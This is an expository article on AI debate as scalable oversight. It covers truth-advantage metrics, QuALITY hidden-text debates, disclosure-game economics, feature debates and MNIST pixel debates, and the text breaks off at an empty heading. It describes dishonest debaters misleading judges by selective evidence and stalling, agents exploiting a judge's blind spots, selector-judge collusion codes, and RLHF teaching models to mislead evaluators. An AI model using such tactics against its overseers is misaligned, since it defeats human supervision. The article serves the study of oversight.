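# When does truth win an AI debate? Checkable evidence, hidden information and the judge

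## What an AI debate is and what it means for truth to have an advantage

An AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks one. The judge may be a person or another AI model, and usually knows less than the debaters or reasons less well. Researchers study debate as a form of scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work their supervisors cannot fully check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate*, basing the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They added that only experiments can settle whether this is true in a given setting.

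An AI debate might be about a short story in which a ferry pilot, Oda, sells her boat the day before a storm. Both debaters have read the story, but the judge has not. The judge must decide whether she sold it to pay her son's fine, which is the correct answer, or because she saw the storm coming. The experimenters assign each debater one answer, regardless of which it would have chosen. The debater assigned the fine is called honest and the other dishonest. Both write their opening arguments at the same time. The honest debater quotes a letter from the court that names the sum due, and the dishonest debater quotes a scene in which Oda frowns at her barometer. In the next round, each has read the other's opening, and the honest debater quotes the line where Oda shakes hands on the sale a week before the barometer falls. After a few rounds, the judge, who has seen perhaps six sentences of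 the story, picks an answer. The debater assigned that answer wins and the other loses.

Some experiments let the judge ask questions between rounds, and some make the debaters speak in turn. In most experiments of this kind, a program checks that each quotation appears word for word in the story.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge questions it. The assigned answer is equally likely to be true or false. If the consultant is assigned the storm, the judge hears about the barometer, asks whether Oda was short of money, and gets a reply about some other passage. Nobody has a reason to bring up the court letter. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used this design and doubled the consultant's allowance of words and quotations, so that each round gave the judge as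 much to read as a round of debate.

Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of something developers already do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that rate well. This rewards truth when the raters can tell true from false, but when they cannot, Michael and colleagues point out, it trains models to sound truthful. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found evidence of this. In its experiments, an imperfect training reward led models to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong, while rewarding only correct answers raised the rate of mistaken approvals much less. Debate still rewards models for convincing the judge, but it adds an opponent who gains by exposing errors. Its success therefore depends largely on whether the true side is easier to argue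 when both sides are rewarded only for convincing.

### The truth advantage and the gain over the judge alone

The truth advantage is how much more often a debater wins with the true answer than an equally skilled debater wins with the false one. It quantifies the 2018 claim. The gain over the judge alone is the judge's accuracy after the debate minus the same judge's accuracy without help. Papers on debate often use a single accuracy figure to represent both.

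In the simplest case that does little harm. When two copies of the same model debate, the honest debater wins exactly when the judge is right, so a judge who is right 74% of the time hands the honest side 74 wins in a hundred and the dishonest side 26. That is a truth advantage of 48 points. If the judge could only guess beforehand, the gain is 24 points. Both numbers look good, and both come from the same 74%. Change the judge's starting point and they part company, as in these invented cases:

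| Case | Judge alone | Judge after debate | Truth advantage | Gain over the judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge can only guess | 50% | 74% | 48 points | 24 points |
| Judge already knows a good deal | 80% | 70% | 40 points | −10 points |
| Wrong answer looks tempting | 30% | 50% | 0 points | 20 points |

In the middle row, the true side wins well over half the time, yet the judge would have been more accurate without the debate. In the bottom row, the debate improves the judge's accuracy a lot, but only from well below half to half, so truth has no advantage.

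Somebody who wants the right answer to the question at hand cares about accuracy, and so about the gain, while somebody training the debaters cares about the score each side can expect. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that a test of oversight should measure the agent score difference, which is an AI's score when it argues for the true answer minus its score when it argues for the false one. In their example, a judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, so the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29, on a logarithmic scale and 20 percentage points in plain win rates.

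Accuracy can mislead outside a symmetrical debate. Suppose, using the same figures, that a judge believes a consultant 80% of the time when it argues for the true answer and 60% of the time when it argues for a false one. If a coin toss picks the consultant's side, the judge is right 80% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, or 60% overall. If the consultant instead chooses its own side and picks the true answer nine times in ten, accuracy rises to 76%. But the judge is no better at telling truth from falsehood, and still believes the consultant 60% of the time when it argues for a false answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give the extreme case of an imaginary procedure in which the judge believes whatever the AI says. If the AI is right nine times in ten, so is the judge, even though the procedure provides no oversight.

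Even for training, debate should still be compared with the judge alone, because a developer could instead reward an AI for agreeing with the unaided judge. In the middle row of the table, that rule would favour the true answer by 60 points (80 wins against 20), more than debate's 40 points.

The definition of the truth advantage also requires equally skilled debaters, and real debaters are rarely equal. If a strong model argues for the fine and a weak one for the storm, a win for the fine may only show which model is stronger. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by making each pair of models debate a question twice, with the sides swapped. It then gives each model two skill ratings on the Elo scale used in chess, one for its debates on the true side and one for its debates on the false side, and takes the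 difference between them. A 200-point lead in Elo means winning about 76% of the time.

### The two baselines and the share of the gap recovered

Hidden-text experiments have two natural reference points for measuring the gain from debate, which mark the lowest and highest results a debate could be expected to produce.

The floor is the judge's accuracy without the source, when Oda's judge sees only the question and the two answers. Khan and colleagues call this setup the naive judge, while Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call it question answering without the article. Careful experiments measure the floor rather than assume it is 50%, because a model may have seen the story in its training data and the wording of the options can sway a guess. The ceiling is the same judge's accuracy with the whole source to read, a setup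 the two papers call the expert judge and question answering with the article, respectively.

The share of the gap recovered places the debate between the two:

(debate − judge without source) / (judge with source − judge without source)

If the judge scores 50% without the story, 90% with it and 74% after a debate, the share is (74 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 24/40, or 60%. A share of 100% means the judge scores as well after the debate as with the story. A share of zero means the debate did not improve the judge's score, and a negative share means the debate lowered it.

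The ratio is convenient for comparing judges of different strength, but it hides the size of the gap. A judge who scores 85% without the source, 90% with it and 88% after a debate has also recovered 60% of the gap, but here that is three points. A one-point error in the debate score then shifts the share by 20 percentage points, against 2.5 in the first example. The ceiling sometimes comes from another source, too. For human judges, Khan and colleagues took a with-source score of 89% from the people who built the question set, and regarded it as a lower bound because Khan and colleagues had kept only the clearest questions. The same phrase can also refer to other endpoints. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a training experiment on mathematics, where the floor is a model trained on a lone judge's verdicts and the ceiling is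 a model trained with an automatic answer checker. Shares from the two kinds of experiment are not directly comparable.

The floor, a judge who has read nothing, is easy to improve on. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that comparing debate with this judge doesn't separate the benefit of the procedure from the benefit of having more information. Giving the judge three random pages of Oda's story would probably help too. Consultancy is supposed to control for this, since the consultant also passes on information. But the judge in a debate always hears the true side, while the judge in a consultancy hears only the false side half the time, and debate may beat consultancy mostly for that reason. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, add that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would never have given makes the baseline artificially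 weak, so they let their AI argue for its own answer. This makes the comparison fairer, but the result then also depends on the AI's own honesty, as the 76% above shows.

Most experiments run the judge-alone condition as a separate test. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead ask each judge for an answer before and after the debate, and arrange for about half the judges to start with the wrong general belief about the topic. This shows how many judges the debate corrects and how many it misleads, which average accuracy hides. Suppose 50 of 100 judges begin with the right answer, and the debate corrects 20 of the mistaken ones but misleads 5 of the others. Accuracy rises from 50% to 65%. A debate that corrected 40 and misled 25 would produce the same gain, but most people would trust it much less.

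### Information asymmetry and capability asymmetry

Oda's judge is no less intelligent than the debaters but has not read the story. This is information asymmetry, in which the debaters have seen material that the judge has not, and the same model can play every part. Under capability asymmetry, everyone sees the same material, but the debaters reason better or know more than the judge. For example, a strong model and its copy might argue over whether a page of code works, before a weaker model that can see the whole page.

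In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asked in what way the debaters know more than the judge. The answer determines what a debate has to accomplish. When the story is hidden from the judge, a good debate reveals the decisive facts. In the code case, as Elasky and colleagues stress, the judge can already see everything and needs help checking the answer.

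Information asymmetry is convenient for experimenters because they can create it at will and remove it by giving the judge the text, which provides the ceiling baseline. Khan and colleagues note that it forces the judge to rely on the debaters, whereas a judge who can see everything may ignore the transcript and solve the problem alone. It also lets the strongest available model act as judge. The drawback is that the setup is less realistic. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues objected that hiding a text limits the judge artificially, since the lasting differences between people and much more capable AI systems are likely to include mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. Khan and colleagues concede that their debaters are stronger only in what they can read.

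Capability asymmetry is harder to define precisely. Carro and colleagues choose a debater model that scores higher than the judges on public benchmarks, but admit that this measure is limited. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give the debaters a calculator and withhold it from the judge. The two asymmetries can also be hard to tell apart. A model that learned about a field in training has information the judge lacks, much like a debater who has read the story, but it may have no text to quote from.

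### The QuALITY questions

Most hidden-text debates take their questions from *QuALITY*, a dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built to test whether machines could understand long documents, without debate in mind. It has 6,737 four-option multiple-choice questions on 381 English texts of about 1,500 to 6,000 words. Three quarters of the texts are stories from Project Gutenberg, an archive of public-domain books. Most of these stories are science fiction, and most date from the 1950s to the 1970s. The other texts are magazine articles and other nonfiction.

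The collection stands out for how its makers checked that the questions were difficult. They paid 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to read each text in full and write ten questions on it. Five other people then tried each question under time pressure. After reading the question and options, they had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to answer. Another three to five people read the whole text without a time limit, answered, and said whether the question had one clear answer, how much of the text it required and which wrong option was the most tempting. If most of the timed readers failed, the question went into the HARD subset, which makes up half the collection. On fresh questions from the collection, the majority answer of three readers without a time limit was right 93.5% of the time, and 89.1% of the time on the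 HARD ones.

Nearly every part of this question set suits a debate. The tempting wrong option gives the dishonest debater a plausible answer to defend, so experimenters drop the other two options and set it against the correct one. Khan and colleagues found this important because current models often concede when asked to defend an obvious falsehood, which makes the judge look better than it is. The long text supplies quotations for both sides. The untimed readers ensure that a correct answer exists, and Khan and colleagues keep only questions that every one of them answered correctly and considered unambiguous. Because the stories are old and obscure, the judge starts out close to undecided. *L-Eval* (2023), a later collection of tests on long texts, reprints one question from the set, which asks why a character named Syme accepted the mission with Tate. The correct option is that he expected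 to collect a reward along the way. Another is that he needed a way back to Earth, and general knowledge won't help a judge choose between them. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's opening estimate for either answer lay between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases. An even start is less certain for AI judges, since public-domain stories may well be in their training data.

The questions also suit arguments that rest on short quotations. *L-Eval* observes that most QuALITY questions can be answered by extracting the right paragraphs, and the ratings that Pang and colleagues collected support this. Readers judged that a HARD question needed a third of the text or more only 26% of the time. In the other cases the deciding evidence fits in a limited part of the story, so a debater who can quote a few hundred characters has a fair chance of showing it to the judge.

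## Why evidence that cannot be faked should favour the true side

In the debates on QuALITY stories, a program checks the quotations, but nobody checks what the debaters say about them. Economists have studied the difference between checkable and uncheckable statements since around 1980, using models of salesmen, lawyers and job applicants rather than debaters. These models show why checkable statements should help the true side and when they stop helping.

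### Cheap talk

Suppose the program did not exist. Oda's judge thinks the fine and the storm are equally likely, and each debater can write anything, including invented quotations. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. In cheap talk, as *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) defines it, the speaker has the same messages to choose from whatever the truth is.

Under these rules the judge learns nothing. The debaters' aims are exactly opposed, so the game has a single value, the probability v that the debater arguing for the fine wins when both play as well as possible. This value depends on what the debaters can say, what they want and how the judge reacts, and none of these changes with the truth about Oda. The debater arguing for the fine therefore wins with probability v whether or not the fine is the true answer. A judge who starts at 50% is right with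 probability ½v + ½(1 − v), which is ½ for any v. The truth advantage and the gain over the judge alone are both zero.

This result assumes that debaters lie as fluently as they tell the truth. Weaker debaters may contradict themselves when they defend a false account, in which case talk alone can help the judge a little. That help should shrink as the debaters improve.

A verifiable message is a statement that a speaker can make only if it is true. In Titova and Zhang's model, each message is a set of possible states of the world that must include the actual one, so the speaker can be vague but cannot lie. A game from an experiment by Frechette (2017) shows the difference this makes. A ball is drawn from an urn that holds two blue balls and one red. The sender knows its colour and wins $2 if the receiver says red, while the receiver wins $2 for a correct guess. A sender who may say anything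 will always say red, so the receiver does best to ignore the message and guess blue, which is right two times in three. Under the verifiable rule, the sender must tell the truth or send no message. The sender then reports every red ball, and a receiver who works out that silence means blue is always right.

### How silence unravels

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, extended this reasoning from two colours to any number of grades. His salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and earns more when the buyer buys more. He can conceal any piece but cannot misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. Milgrom proved that the salesman always ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer. He credits essentially the same argument to a 1980 working paper by Sanford Grossman. Later economists usually cite both men for the result, which they call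 unravelling.

Suppose Oda's boat has a survey grade from 1 to 10, all grades are equally likely, and a buyer pays more the higher she expects the grade to be. Oda can show the buyer the survey certificate or withhold it.

1. If no owner ever showed a certificate, the buyer would expect a grade of 5.5. Owners with a 6 or better would then gain by showing theirs.
2. A buyer who sees no certificate now expects something between 1 and 5, or 3 on average. Owners with a 4 or a 5 gain by showing theirs.
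3. That leaves grades 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so the owner with a 3 shows it.
4. The average of the last two grades is 1.5, so the owner with a 2 shows it as well. Only an owner with a 1 has nothing to gain, and the buyer treats silence as a 1.

Milgrom's own proof is shorter. The salesman can always show all his data, so he never gives a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full data would justify. Since her estimates are never too low, any that were too high would make her too optimistic on average, which cannot happen if she reasons correctly. Her estimate must therefore match the full data in every case.

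The result depends on the buyer being sceptical enough to assume the worst that is consistent with the salesman's report, not on his honesty. It also requires her to pay attention to his reports. Milgrom notes another equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman says nothing useful, but he excludes it because a buyer would hardly ignore precise evidence relevant to her own purchase.

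### When a lone speaker can hide something

Milgrom pointed out that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", but in many settings she can't. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, reviews models in which the speaker may have little or no evidence and cannot prove the lack of it. Unravelling fails in all of them. Suppose that half of all boats in the boat example were never surveyed. An owner with a bad certificate can then hide it and pass for an owner with none. Owners with grades 1 to 4 now hide their certificates, and the rest show them. Among the boats with no certificate on display, there are ten unsurveyed boats, with an average grade of 5.5, for every four with hidden certificates, which average 2.5. The buyer therefore expects a grade of about 4.6, so an owner with a 4 does better by hiding the certificate and an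 owner with a 5 does better by showing it.

Jiang's example is a new hedge fund that trades on internal money before it opens to investors. Investors don't know when trading began, so the manager can drop the early results and show a record that starts later. However long the record is, an investor can't rule out a bad stretch before it.

A different failure can arise because many decisions are a choice between a few options, unlike the boat buyer's, who pays a little more for each small improvement in her estimate. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, work through a seller whose product has a quality anywhere between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, he profits only from selling a bundle, which the buyer takes if she expects a quality of at least ¾. The seller can prove that the quality is above ½ and say no more. The average between ½ and 1 is exactly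 ¾, so she buys. He sells the bundle half the time, though a fully informed buyer would take it only a quarter of the time. A seller with a product of quality 0.9 has no reason to reveal more, since he makes the sale anyway. Full disclosure is still a possible equilibrium here, but not the only one.

Some speakers also gain nothing by revealing everything. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) describe a shopper who proves exactly how much she would pay, and the shop then charges her that amount. They show that in games like this, equilibrium can involve full disclosure, partial disclosure or none. They also list obstacles from earlier work, including the cost of disclosure and naive listeners who draw no conclusion from silence.

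### An opponent with the same evidence

An opponent who holds the same evidence and wants the opposite result removes most of these obstacles. If Oda hides a certificate with a 3 on it, a rival with a copy will show it. If the seller proves only that quality is above ½, a rival can prove that it is 0.6, and the buyer leaves the bundle. All the information comes out if, in every possible state of the world, some speaker wants that state known, a result that the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica trace to a 1986 paper by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. A debate between two answers meets this condition because, whichever answer is true, one debater wins if the judge finds out.

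*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the conventional belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts, and finds it only partly right. A decision-maker who reasons strategically and knows both the relevant variables and the parties' interests may be able to draw out the facts through scepticism alone, without competition. One who lacks this sophistication or knowledge generally can't rely on competition to make up for it. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can take the place of sophistication.

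In theory, a sharp judge could manage without a debate, using a single consultant and verified quotations. If the consultant argued for the storm and never quoted anything about money, she would infer that the passages about money don't help the consultant's case. In practice, she would first have to suspect that the story contains a court letter. In a debate she doesn't have to, because the other debater quotes the letter. But an opponent can't help when there isn't enough room for the decisive facts or when neither side can prove them.

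### Nine coin flips

Debates limit how much each side can show. Milgrom studied such a limit for a lone salesman whose buyer can take in only k of his N observations. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman shows the k best ones, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one shown. She learns his best facts and an upper bound on the rest, but she is still uncertain about a lot.

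A small example with two opposed debaters shows how much the limit matters. Nine fair coins are tossed, and the true answer is whichever side, heads or tails, came up more often. Both debaters see all nine coins, and the judge sees only the coins they show. Each debater must show r coins that favour its answer, and neither can fake a coin. The honest debater always has at least five to show. The dishonest debater has at most four, and if it has fewer than r, the judge knows it is lying. If both debaters show r coins, the judge guesses.

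The losing side of the count has four coins in 126 of every 256 cases, three in 84, two in 36, one in 9 and none in 1. For r = 3, the liar falls short if it has two coins or fewer, which is 46 cases out of 256, or 18%. The judge is right in all of those cases and in half of the other 82%, so it is right 59% of the time.

| Coins each side must show (r) | Liar falls short | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|
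| 1 | 0.4% | 50% |
| 2 | 4% | 52% |
| 3 | 18% | 59% |
| 4 | 51% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The fifth coin helps the judge about as much as the first four together. At r = 4 she may see eight of the nine coins, four supporting each answer, and still be unable to tell which answer is right. Every coin she sees is genuine, and the liar avoids being exposed by choosing which ones to show.

The liar's chances also depend on how one-sided the evidence is. If each side must show three coins, the liar can do so with a 6–3 split but not a 7–2 split. Larger collections of facts tend to be proportionally more balanced, which helps the liar. If each side had to show 33 of 99 coins, still a third, the liar would fall short less than once in a thousand tosses of the whole set. Fortunately for debate, most questions aren't settled by counting facts. One court letter can be stronger evidence than a dozen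 frowns at a barometer, and then the honest debater needs to quote only the letter.

### Making the reply count

The judge of the nine coins could do better than guess. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) studies a similar problem with five facts, each favouring one of two debaters. The debaters cannot lie, and the listener wants to side with the one favoured by most of the facts. Three facts favouring the same debater would settle the matter, but the listener can hear only two in total. If all 32 arrangements of the facts are equally likely, a listener who heard one fact from each debater, and guessed whenever both could present one, would be right 53% of the time.

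Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rules that lead to the fewest mistakes. The best rule gives the wrong result in 4 of the 32 arrangements when one debater gives both arguments, in 5 when both speak at once, and in 3 when one speaks and the other replies. With a reply, the listener is therefore right 91% of the time after hearing only two facts.

The gain comes from restricting which replies count. If the first debater raises fact 5, the listener accepts only fact 1 or fact 4 as an answer. An opponent who can show neither reveals that both favour the first debater, who therefore holds facts 1, 4 and 5, a majority. The other replies work in much the same way. Fact 1 must be answered with fact 2, fact 2 with 3 or 5, fact 3 with 4, and fact 4 with 2 or 5. The rule fails when, for example, only facts 1 and 2 favour the first debater. The first debater raises fact 1, the opponent can't produce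 fact 2, and the wrong side wins.

These rules look arbitrary. Oddly, fact 3 doesn't answer fact 1 and fact 1 doesn't answer fact 3, so whichever the first debater raises beats the other. Glazer and Rubinstein suspect that people's sense of a good reply has a similar logic. They asked 58 students to rebut an expert's report on Tuesday's television programmes with an equally good report on either Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% chose Wednesday, although nothing made it more relevant. This is thin evidence, and the two economists admit that their intuition needs more experiments. Still, the model shows that a judge who weighs each argument separately loses what she could have learned from a failed reply.

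### Feature debates

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a model of AI debate in which the debaters can only reveal facts. A world is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and each question is about the value of some function f of that list. The debaters know the whole list. They name their answers at the same time and then take turns revealing features, one each per round for N rounds. The judge starts with correct probabilities for every possible world, updates on the 2N features she sees, and estimates f. A debater scores by answering closer to this estimate than its opponent. The pixel debates of Irving and colleagues, where the features are the pixels of an image, inspired the model.

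Kovařík and Carey leave out lies because the judge can check one feature per debate and an opponent would point out any lie, so lying would lose. They call a debate truth-promoting if the true answer wins whenever both sides play optimally.

Their main positive result is that a debate of N rounds is truth-promoting if f depends on N features or fewer, because either debater can reveal all of those features whatever the other does. With even one more relevant feature, this is no longer guaranteed. For some questions the error is then ½ on average and can reach 1, the maximum, in the worst case.

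The guarantee is cautious because it has to cover every function of that many features. The nine-coin majority question depends on nine features, so the guarantee would call for nine rounds, though five are enough. Finding out whether the number of heads is odd does take nine rounds, because a judge who has seen only eight coins is still at 50%. Unless one debater can show all nine coins by itself, the best answer for both is "50%", and the debate accomplishes nothing.

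#### Unfair questions and stalling

Some questions are lopsided. Suppose the answer is yes exactly when ten independent features all hold, each with probability ½, and all ten do hold. In a three-round debate, the honest debater reveals three of them while its opponent reveals irrelevant features. The judge puts the chance that the other seven hold at 1 in 128, so the false answer wins easily.

This failure happens in large part because Kovařík and Carey's judge treats the features as if they had been picked at random, ignoring that each debater chose them to win. Milgrom's buyer would notice that the debater arguing for "no" needed only one false feature to prove its case and didn't show one. She would conclude that there isn't one, and answer yes. The same scepticism doesn't help with the odd-or-even question, because no single coin favours either side and the judge can infer nothing from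 one that isn't shown.

The false side can also win by stalling. Kovařík and Carey add an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix to a question, and the two cancel out in the judge's estimate until someone mentions one of them. The dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's estimate collapses, and the honest debater has to use a round to reveal the fix. In Oda's case, the dishonest debater might quote a clerk who calls the court letter a forgery, and the honest debater would have to use its next quotation on the clerk's apology. In a harsher version, each problem takes several rounds to answer, and if there are enough of them, the honest debater never gets to its own case.

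#### When evidence adds up

In the model, truth does better when each feature is independent evidence for or against a single claim. Each feature then moves the judge's belief, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), by its own fixed amount, and each debater presents its strongest features first. Any error comes from evidence that neither side had time to present.

In an invented example, the true side has ten pieces of evidence worth one unit each and the false side has two worth three units each, measured in natural log-odds. All the evidence together favours the truth by 10 to 6, so a judge who began undecided and heard all of it would give the truth a 98% probability. But if each side presents one piece per round, after two rounds the judge has heard 2 units against 6 and gives the truth about 2%. The sides are level after six rounds, and the truth pulls ahead in the seventh.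 Short debates therefore favour the side whose evidence is concentrated, whether or not it is the true side.

Approximate answers can come much sooner if the importance of the facts falls off quickly and in a known way. In one version of the model, each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature can affect the answer twice as much as the next. The error after N rounds is then at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L limits how much the answer can vary and ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N, rounded down. This means the error is at most L/8 after nine rounds and L/16 after sixteen.

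Kovařík and Carey also propose a warning sign that doesn't require knowing the truth. If swapping the order of speakers makes a big difference to who wins, the debate probably doesn't track the truth well. They show that the error is at least half of the largest difference that order can make to the judge's final estimate. But a debate can pass this test and still mislead the judge. In the invented case above, order makes no difference, and after two rounds the judge is still almost certain of the wrong answer.

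Kovařík and Carey list several of the model's omissions, including judges with biased starting beliefs, debaters of unequal skill, and threats or bribes. They consider the lack of high-level claims especially important. A real debater can say "this brown patch is the dog's ear" and commit itself to everything that follows from that claim. The dispute can then narrow to one pixel that the judge can check. This could make debates far shorter than the feature counts suggest, and debates that settle on a single step rely on the same idea.

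### Facts that nobody can prove

All these models assume that the speaker with the better case can prove the decisive facts, given enough room. But a true answer may have no passage to quote, for instance if it depends on something that never happens in the story. Having an opponent doesn't solve this, because the opponent has the same text. Missing evidence can still help the judge if the text would contain a supporting passage were the false answer true. When the debater defending that answer can't quote one, a sceptical judge can count that against it.

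The check may also be limited. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, consider a listener who has to judge a request that depends on two facts and can check only one of them. To be right as often as possible, she must decide in advance which fact to check after each thing the speaker might say, and when to accept the request. Silva (2024), in *Information transmission in persuasion models with imperfect verification*, looks at a decision-maker who can't verify the speaker's statement directly but sees a signal correlated with what the speaker knows. Whether the speaker is worth hearing then depends on how the signal and the speaker's information are related. Silva applies this to employees who appraise their own work, and argues that these appraisals are useful only under certain conditions.

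In a debate with verified quotations, the program reliably checks that the quoted words appear in the text. It does not check a debater's claims about what the words mean, and a judge who cannot see the surrounding text cannot verify those claims either.

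## Debates made only of evidence: revealing pixels and selecting sentences

In some experiments, debaters can only point at parts of an image or a text. They cannot add unchecked claims, as debaters can around their quotations in a debate about Oda's story. These experiments resemble the feature debates of Kovařík and Carey, but use a real, fallible judge instead of an ideal one.

### The pixel debates

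Irving and colleagues ran the first such experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two players see the whole image, but the judge, a small neural network, does not. One player argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. Without using words or altering the image, they take turns revealing single pixels until the judge has seen four or, in a second version, six.

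Irving and colleagues trained the judge, a neural network, before the debates. They used tens of thousands of batches of images, each labelled with the correct digit and showing only four or six pixels, picked at random from the lit pixels that form the digit. The judge then recognised 48.2% of digits from four random pixels and 59.4% from six. They kept it fixed during the debates, because training it alongside the players would have required the true answers, and debate is meant for cases where nobody has them.

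The players needed no training. Before each move, a program ran a tree search of 10,000 trials, playing out possible continuations, scoring the resulting sets of pixels with the judge, and spending more trials on the moves that had done well so far. Because both players could test moves on the actual judge, the results come close to a debate between players who know exactly what will convince it.

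In the main version, the liar had to name its false digit before either player revealed a pixel, and the judge compared only the two named digits. The program played this game separately for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss for the honest player if any lie succeeded. In the other version, the liar did not name a digit and won whenever the judge's best guess among all ten digits was wrong.

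| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player wins, liar names no digit | Honest player wins, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last two columns also give the judge's accuracy after a debate. With six pixels and a committed liar, the truth advantage is 78 points and the gain over random pixels is about 30 points.

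Commitment helps because a liar who has claimed a 6 can't switch to an 8 when the honest player's pixels rule out the 6. It also makes the order of play matter less. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 51.0% of games when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. With commitment, it won 83.8% and 86.7%. Kovařík and Carey proposed treating a large effect of speaking order as a warning sign, which here points to the version without commitment, where the honest player won less often.

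### What a liar can do with real pixels

In one of the published games, the image shows a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which the two digits share. The honest player replies with pixels from the top right corner, where most 6s have no ink. Every pixel the liar reveals has to be lit in the true image, so the liar can only use strokes that also suit its false digit, while the honest player can use any stroke in the image. In their summary for OpenAI, Irving and colleagues suggest that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie.

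The liar still won 11.1% of the six-pixel games, mostly by claiming an 8 or a 9. A 5 was especially easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. On a calculator display, an 8 lights every bar that a 5 does and two more. To refute the 8, the honest player would have to show that those two strokes are missing, but the rules let players reveal only lit pixels. Irving and colleagues think these successes are probably an artefact of that rule, since revealing one black pixel in the right place would expose the lie.

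The liar can also exploit flaws in the judge. The judge is a network trained on random pixels, so it treats six carefully chosen pixels as if they had been picked at random. A player who can consult it thousands of times per move may find a combination that misleads it for reasons no person would recognise. The honest player can do the same, and the 2018 figures don't show how much of the honest player's success depends on this.

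### What the opponent adds

The 2018 experiment compared debate with random pixels but not with pixels chosen by a single player. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, added that comparison. The experimenters divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four. In their version of consultancy, a lone agent sees the whole image and picks both an answer and the cells to support it. It commits to whatever answer the judge will score highest, whether or not it is true. In the debates, an opponent chooses two of the four cells and tries to lower that score. The experimenters measured how often the agent committed to the true answer.

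Their first judge resembled the one from 2018, trained on random cells and then frozen. Against this judge, the lone agent became less truthful the harder it searched. An agent that could not search chose the answer that the judge favoured on average over every possible set of four cells. Perfect search lowered the lone agent's accuracy by 3.1 to 22.8 points across six sets of images, because it found unusual combinations of cells that made false answers look good. Debate resisted this, and with perfect search on both sides it beat the lone agent by 4.8 to 22.9 points on all six sets.

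But debate never beat the agent with no search ability by more than 2.9 points, however strong the players were. The experimenters concluded that the opponent mostly kept the agent away from the judge's blind spots and revealed little evidence that the averaging hadn't already found.

They then trained new judges on the cells that players actually chose under each procedure, again with the true answers, and debate lost its advantage. On the digits, when the judge could see the agent's claim, the lone agent committed to the right answer 94.4% of the time, compared with about 94% for the best debates. This fits the theory of Milgrom and Roberts, in which a listener who is sceptical enough may not need competing speakers. A judge that has learned how players choose evidence to persuade it can largely make up for the lack of an opponent.

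Two features of the set-up limit how far the results apply to harder questions. A few random cells of a digit are informative, but the experimenters point out that a few random lines of a book would rarely help with a specific question. The trained judges also needed thousands of images with known answers. A person supervising an AI on questions that nobody else can answer is closer to the frozen judge, and with that judge the opponent did help against a strong searcher.

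When a judge is trained together with a helpful selector, the two can develop a code. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) gives an example in which the selector signals one class by showing a fish and another by showing a fruit. The classifier is then always right, even though neither feature is related to the class. The remedy is to add a hostile selector, so that a verifier called Arthur receives real features of an input either from Merlin, who supports the correct class, or from an adversary who supports a wrong one. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends the idea and calls this adversary Morgana.

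*Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023) defines two measures for this game. Completeness is the probability that the helpful selector convinces Arthur when the claim is true, and soundness is the probability that nobody can convince him when the claim is false. If a lie succeeds with probability one minus soundness, a lone speaker's truth advantage is completeness minus that probability.

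### Selecting sentences from a text

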